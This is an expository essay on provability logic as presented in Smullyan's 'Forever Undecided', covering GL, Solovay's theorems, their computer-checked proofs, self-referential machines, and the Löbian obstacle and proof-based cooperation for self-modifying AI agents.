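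GL looks absurd as an account of necessity. Smullyan says that it appeared only in the mid-1970s, and that logicians arrived at it from Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem rather than by thinking about necessity.

### A universe with a beginning

In chapter 22 of *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan explains these logics with a universe of reasoners who have complete confidence in their elders. Each inhabitant accepts or rejects each proposition, follows the truth tables and rejects ⊥. Bp means that p is necessarily true, and an inhabitant accepts Bp exactly when both his parents accept p. Smullyan calls a proposition *established* if every inhabitant accepts it.

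The established propositions obey the laws of K. For instance, if someone's parents both accept p and p → q, they both accept q, so he accepts (Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq. Day and night from the last section also fit this pattern if we allow single parents, with each as the other's only parent.

Now suppose that an inhabitant accepts Bp when all his *ancestors* accept p. An ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor, so if an inhabitant accepts Bp, all his ancestors accept Bp too. He therefore accepts BBp, which gives K4.

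For GL, the universe must also have had a beginning, so that every line of ancestors, traced back, eventually reaches someone with no parents. Suppose Ann rejects Bp. Then some ancestor of hers rejects p. If that ancestor has an ancestor who rejects p, we move back to him and repeat. The search must end at someone, say Yves, who rejects p although all his ancestors accept it. Yves accepts Bp and rejects p, so he rejects Bp → p. Since he is Ann's ancestor, she rejects B(Bp → p). So everyone who accepts B(Bp → p) also accepts Bp, which is the law of GL.

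The first inhabitants have no ancestors who could reject anything, so they accept Bp for every p, including B⊥. They therefore reject ¬B⊥, so ¬B⊥ is not established, which is the family-tree version of the second incompleteness theorem.

| Reasoner | Logic | Law it adds | An inhabitant accepts Bp when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3 | K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | his parents accept p |
| Type 4 | K4 | Bp → BBp | his ancestors accept p |
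| Type G | GL | B(Bp → p) → Bp | his ancestors accept p, and the universe had a beginning |

If the inhabitants are called "possible worlds", these universes are the models that Kripke introduced in the late 1950s. Krister Segerberg proved that every formula established in all universes of the third kind is a theorem of GL. Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) prove this in *The Logic of Provability* using only finite models. It follows that a computer can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL.

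### Why necessity and provability part ways

Lewis also thought that whatever is necessary is true, so he added Bp → p to K4, which gives the system S4. In the family universe, Bp → p holds if everyone counts as his own ancestor, but then a line of ancestors could go on forever by repeating the same person.

Combining S4 and GL would describe a reasoner who is both conceited and modest, and the resulting system is inconsistent. S4 has Bp → p as an axiom, so by the second rule it proves B(Bp → p). GL then gives Bp, and from Bp and Bp → p we get p. Since p can be any proposition, the combined system proves ⊥.

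In a short 1933 paper, Gödel had suggested reading B as provability. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, note that he connected provability with S4, although his second incompleteness theorem shows that provability in a formal system of arithmetic does not obey S4.

### Solovay's theorem

GL is correct about arithmetic, and in the 1970s Robert Solovay proved that it misses no general laws of provability. A modal formula becomes a sentence of arithmetic when each letter is replaced with an arithmetical sentence and B is read as "is provable in Peano arithmetic". As Japaridze and de Jongh present it, Solovay's first theorem says that Peano arithmetic proves the resulting sentence for every choice of replacements if and only if the formula is a theorem of GL. The theorem also covers many other systems, provided that they contain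 enough arithmetic and prove that a computation halts only when it does halt.

The hard part is to show that if GL does not prove a formula, some choice of sentences for its letters makes the result unprovable in Peano arithmetic. By Segerberg's result, there is a finite family in which somebody rejects the formula. Solovay defines a function that starts at an extra descendant of the whole family and goes through the proofs in Peano arithmetic one by one. When it reaches a proof that it will not stop for good at a certain ancestor of its present position, it moves to that ancestor. Since the family is finite and nobody is his own ancestor, the function eventually stops. In fact it never moves, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, and for each member of the family it is consistent with Peano arithmetic that the function ends there. Solovay then replaces each letter with the sentence "the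 function ends at someone who accepts this letter", so that provability in Peano arithmetic matches the pattern of acceptance in the family.

Solovay's second theorem shows that the formulas that are always *true*, whether or not Peano arithmetic can prove them, are the theorems of a logic called S. S adds every formula Bp → p to GL but drops the rule that a proof of p gives Bp, so the contradiction between GL and S4 does not arise. Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but Peano arithmetic does not prove this about itself.

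### What a computer has checked

Saitou and Noguchi have written proofs of these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs cover both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, the completeness of GL for finite models, and both of Solovay's theorems. They first completed the incompleteness proofs in September 2024 and the proof of Solovay's first theorem in April 2025. Saitou and Noguchi used no AI-generated code up to that point, but they did use AI for some of the other proofs in modal and provability logic.

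Computer-checked proofs of incompleteness date back to Shankar's work in 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier version that carried out the whole argument for the second incompleteness theorem within arithmetic. Russell O'Connor's proof assumed several necessary facts as axioms, and Lawrence Paulson's used a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi also know of no earlier computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem.

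Part of their work follows the same plan as Smullyan's puzzles. They first prove the incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem for any notion of provability that meets the type 4 conditions, provided the system can construct the self-referring sentences. They then prove that provability in arithmetic meets those conditions. They also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and never proves that a computation halts when it doesn't. This answers a question Smullyan raises in chapter 21 of *Forever Undecided*, whether any consistent and stable system of type G exists, though he answers it later in the book with simpler systems.

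Saitou and Noguchi have not finished checking a stronger form of Solovay's theorem, in which one fixed choice of sentences works for every formula that GL does not prove. Bp → BBp follows from the other axioms of GL, and Smullyan asks his readers to derive it in chapter 18, but Saitou and Noguchi include it as an axiom instead of proving it because they found the derivation "a tedious puzzle".

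## What carries over to machines, people and artificial agents

In Smullyan's puzzles, a native's statement gives a visitor a proposition k for which the visitor believes k ↔ ¬Bk. Nobody speaks to a formal system, so it has to get such a sentence another way. In chapter 26 of *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan describes two small machines that produce such sentences themselves. The simpler one belongs to Inspector Craig, a detective in Smullyan's stories.

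### Craig's machine

Craig's machine prints sentences built from six symbols: ⊥, →, two brackets, P and R. ⊥ is false and → has its usual truth table. PX is true if the machine can print X. (XRY) is true if the machine can print (XRX) → Y. This last definition isn't circular, even though R appears in its own explanation, because the truth of (XRY) depends only on whether the machine can print a certain string, not on whether that string is true.

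The machine can print any of these axioms at any time, with ¬X short for X → ⊥:

- every tautology;
- P(X → Y) → (PX → PY);
- PX → PPX;
- (XRY) ↔ P((XRX) → Y).

The machine also has two rules. After printing X and X → Y, it can print Y, and after printing X, it can print PX. It is therefore of type 4, with P in place of B.

Substituting ⊥ for both X and Y in the last axiom gives (⊥R⊥) ↔ P((⊥R⊥) → ⊥). Let G be the sentence (⊥R⊥) → ⊥. The axiom is then (⊥R⊥) ↔ PG. Since G is the denial of (⊥R⊥), the machine can also print G ↔ ¬PG. G is true exactly when the machine cannot print it. By Gödel's second theorem, if the machine is consistent, it cannot print ¬P⊥.

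We can prove that the machine is consistent by showing that everything it prints is true. The second and third axioms are true because they describe what the two rules allow, and the fourth restates the definition of R. Now suppose the machine printed a false sentence, and consider the first one. It is not an axiom. If the machine got it from X and X → Y, it had printed both of those earlier, so they were true, and so was Y. If the sentence is PX, the machine had already printed X, so PX is true. So there is no first false sentence, and therefore none at all. The machine never prints ⊥, which is false. It never prints P⊥ either, so it leaves its own consistency undecided.

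Craig's friend McCulloch notices that the machine doesn't need R. The machine is of type G, so it can print (⊥R⊥) ↔ P⊥, as Smullyan shows. The sentence G is therefore equivalent to ¬P⊥, the statement that the machine is consistent.

### Self-reference from numbers

Craig built self-reference into his fourth axiom, whereas Gödel had to construct it from ordinary arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that a statement about numbers could also describe formulas. Let A(n) be a formula meaning "putting the number n into formula number n gives an unprovable sentence". This formula has a number too, say a. Then A(a) means that putting a into formula number a gives an unprovable sentence. That sentence is A(a), so A(a) means that A(a) is unprovable.

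The other machine in chapter 26, which belongs to the logician Malcolm Fergusson, uses numbers in this way. Its symbol ⊥ has the number 2, and its string Pd has the number 16. Pd(m,n) means that the machine can print the sentence made up of expression m, the numbers m and n in brackets, an arrow, and expression n. Pd(16,2) therefore means that the machine can print Pd(16,2) → ⊥, so the sentence Pd(16,2) → ⊥ is true exactly when the machine cannot print it.

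Smullyan found an even shorter method in a 2013 article, and *Smullyan's truth and provability* (Kurahashi and Tominaga, 2024) makes it precise. A sentence is a predicate H followed by a string, and it is true if H applies to that string. The prefix r stands for "repeat", and rH applies to a predicate K if H applies to KK. If we take rH as K, the sentence rHrH is true exactly when H applies to rHrH. If H means "unprintable", rHrH is Gödel's sentence again.

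Kurahashi and Tominaga also prove that every predicate in such a system has a self-referring sentence of this kind exactly when no predicate picks out the false sentences. One direction is easy to see, because if a sentence is true exactly when H applies to it, H cannot apply to all and only the false sentences.

### Why the theorem is no reason for doubt

In chapter 13, Smullyan quotes an unnamed popular writer who claimed that, by Gödel's theorem, "we can never know that Arithmetic is consistent". Smullyan calls this "sheer nonsense". Craig's machine is a good counterexample, because we know it is consistent even though it cannot print ¬P⊥, the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Only an inconsistent machine of this kind would print ¬P⊥, so we should expect a consistent one to fail to prove its consistency.

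Arithmetic is a harder case than Craig's machine. Peano arithmetic can prove that Craig's machine is consistent, so even a cautious mathematician can accept the proof. Proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent requires assuming something it cannot prove, and a person who seriously doubted the system might doubt that assumption too. Smullyan simply says that only true propositions are provable in arithmetic. He is right that the theorem gives no reason for doubt, but it limits what we can say to somebody who already has doubts.

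Some systems come close to proving their own consistency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the standard system of set theory, can prove the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. Any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so these proofs together cover every possible contradiction. But ZFC cannot combine them into a single proof of its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

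### People

The machines meet Smullyan's definitions exactly, but people do not. People lack the endless time that type 1 requires, and they forget things, fail to notice what they believe, and change their minds. People who contradict themselves do not come to believe everything. In chapter 9 of *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan imagines a visitor who hears the native's remark, says "That's interesting," and walks away.

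The arguments are short enough for a person to follow. The conceited listener reaches a false belief about himself in only five steps, and anyone who shares his starting beliefs could take the same steps, but might not. For people, the theorems therefore show which beliefs cannot survive careful thought, but do not predict what anyone will end up believing.

Another difference is that most people think at least one of their beliefs is false. Smullyan shows in chapter 14 that a reasoner who believes this must be right. If he were wrong, all his beliefs would be true, including this one. Yet a type 1 reasoner contradicts himself if he can list his other beliefs and thinks the mistake is on the list, because he puts them all together and concludes that they are all true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence of a book but apologise in the preface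 for its errors.

An author like this seems sensible, because confidence comes in degrees. If she is 99% sure of each of 300 claims, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is about 5%. Smullyan's reasoners either believe a proposition or do not, so they cannot express degrees of confidence.

Formal models of belief in economics and philosophy make similar idealizations. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that several standard models fail for agents who can think about self-referring sentences. In the most common logic of belief, KD45, an agent is in effect a type 4 reasoner who believes that he is consistent. If he also believes k ↔ ¬Bk, he becomes inconsistent. Ahrenbach therefore drops the law Bp → BBp, keeps the belief in consistency, and adds the rule that an agent who believes p does not believe that he doesn't know p.

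For belief, dropping this law removes the contradiction with k ↔ ¬Bk, as the example of day and night showed. But the same approach does not work for knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the law Kp → p, where Kp means "he knows p", and the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves. If the logic proves p ↔ ¬Kp, the counterpart of "You will never know that I am a knight", then by the argument from that puzzle it also proves p. The agent therefore knows p, which makes p false. This argument does not use the law Kp → KKp, so dropping that law does not remove the contradiction.

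### Degrees of belief

Some paradoxes of self-reference remain even when beliefs have probabilities. Suppose a native says, "At noon tomorrow, you will be less than half sure that I am a knight." If the visitor knows exactly how sure he is at noon, he cannot consistently hold any degree of confidence. If he is less than half sure, he knows that the remark is true and should be certain that the native is a knight. Otherwise, he knows that it is false and should be certain that the native is a knave.

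He can avoid this if he knows his own confidence only approximately. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm faces a new remark like the native's every day, its probabilities for these remarks approach one half. It can determine that each probability is close to one half, but not whether it is above or below.

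If the algorithm works from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it becomes almost certain that no proof below a given length leads to a contradiction, even if that length grows very quickly from day to day. But its probability that the axioms are consistent never approaches 1. It also has a form of trust in itself. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, its current probability for that statement is roughly 90% or more. This resembles Bp → p, but does not lead to a contradiction. The guarantees hold only in the long run, however, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

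*Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises the same possibility for programs that estimate a quantity from arguments that may fall short of proof. Such a program would trust itself if just learning that a good argument for a high estimate exists made it raise its estimate, before it saw the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but testing the proposal properly requires a clearer idea of how the program would work.

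### The Löbian obstacle

Trusting one's own future conclusions becomes a practical problem when a machine can rewrite its own program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described a basic difficulty two years earlier in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that share its important properties, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

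Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. Let s be the proposition that a particular action is safe. If the successor takes this action, it must have found a proof of s, so the first agent can conclude Bs. For the first agent to conclude that the action is safe, it also needs Bs → s.

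The agent cannot work out in advance everything its successor will do, particularly if the successor is more intelligent. So it needs Bs → s for every action the successor might take, where s is the statement that the action is safe. Smullyan's conceited reasoner makes the same assumption about its own beliefs. By Löb's theorem, the system proves Bs → s only if it also proves s. The agent can therefore approve its successor's actions only by proving each one safe itself, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

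Smullyan's reasoners are a natural introduction to this problem, and Ahrenbach introduces it with them, drawing on Smullyan's 1986 conference paper rather than the book. Much of this discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Tiling Agents* refers readers to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper.

Another introduction, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, includes a puzzle that misapplies the theorem. Löb's theorem lets us infer p once we have proved Bp → p. The puzzle only assumes Bp → p, and wrongly concludes that (Bp → p) → p is always true. Since Bp → p is true whenever p is unprovable, every unprovable statement would then be true, including 2 = 1.

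### Ways around it

An agent could build a successor that uses a weaker system. If we add Bp → p to Peano arithmetic for every p, with B still referring to the original system, the new system can establish the old one's soundness, but not its own. An agent using the new system can then approve a successor that uses the old one. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, and the systems keep getting weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

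The same paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent keeps control over actions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. This makes the problem easier but gives the machine less freedom to improve itself.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He gives one kind of environment where this works, a causal graph with a particular structure.

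It may also help to prove something weaker than safety. James Payor describes a small result in which a proof-based agent trusts a copy of itself with future decisions by proving that there will be proofs of safety. In the example above, the agent can easily prove that its successor will act only if Bs is true. Somebody who trusts the formal system can then conclude s, but the agent itself has not proved s.

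In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs be required to supply a proof with each change, and suggests that advances in software verification and large language models make this worth trying. If a fixed checker examines every proof, the program does not need to trust all its future proofs in advance. But replacing the checker would raise the question of trust again.

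Ahrenbach's weaker logic of belief would not solve the agent's problem. It allows an agent to believe that it is consistent, but this agent needs to believe Bp → p for every p. Dropping Bp → BBp does not make that conceit safe, because the native's remark makes any conceited, normal reasoner of type 1 inconsistent.

A different approach is to stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in. If the outcome depends only on how such an agent behaves, and not on how it reaches its decisions, then for every plan that involves rewriting itself there is an equally good plan with the same behaviour and no rewriting. So if the agent picks its whole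 plan at once, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything at once has no later decisions to trust. They also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. For this agent they have to assume that if another plan is at least as good overall as its own, each action in that plan will also look at least as good to it. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The assumption closely resembles conceit, though it does not produce a contradiction here. They then try more detailed assumptions, but describe their results as sketches that are still far from giving practical advice.

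### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would rather both cooperate than both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz and colleagues study programs that can read each other's code before they choose.

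A program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects, will cooperate with an exact copy of itself, even though each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let c be the proposition that the program cooperates with its copy. Since the two behave alike, c ↔ Bc is provable from their code. This is Henkin's sentence, so c is provable by Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate.

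The programs do not have to be identical. Let a be the proposition that the first program cooperates, and b the proposition that the second does. Each program cooperates exactly when the system proves that the other does, so a ↔ Bb and b ↔ Ba. A proof of "a and b" would give proofs of both a and b, which would make both programs cooperate. So the system proves B(a and b) → (a and b), and by Löb's theorem it proves "a and b".

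A program that always defects cannot exploit this strategy, because a sound system never proves that the defector will cooperate. However, the strategy also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would give it a higher score.

A small change to the rule reverses the result. Suppose a program cooperates *unless* it can prove that its copy will defect. Then c ↔ ¬B¬c, and therefore ¬c ↔ B¬c. By Löb's theorem the system proves ¬c, so both copies defect, even though this rule sounds more generous. The native's statement "You will never believe that I am a knave" turns out to be false by the same argument.

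These arguments assume that the programs can search through proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and if it stops too early it may miss the proof it needs. Ahrenbach explains that in 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and used it to design programs that cooperate within such limits.
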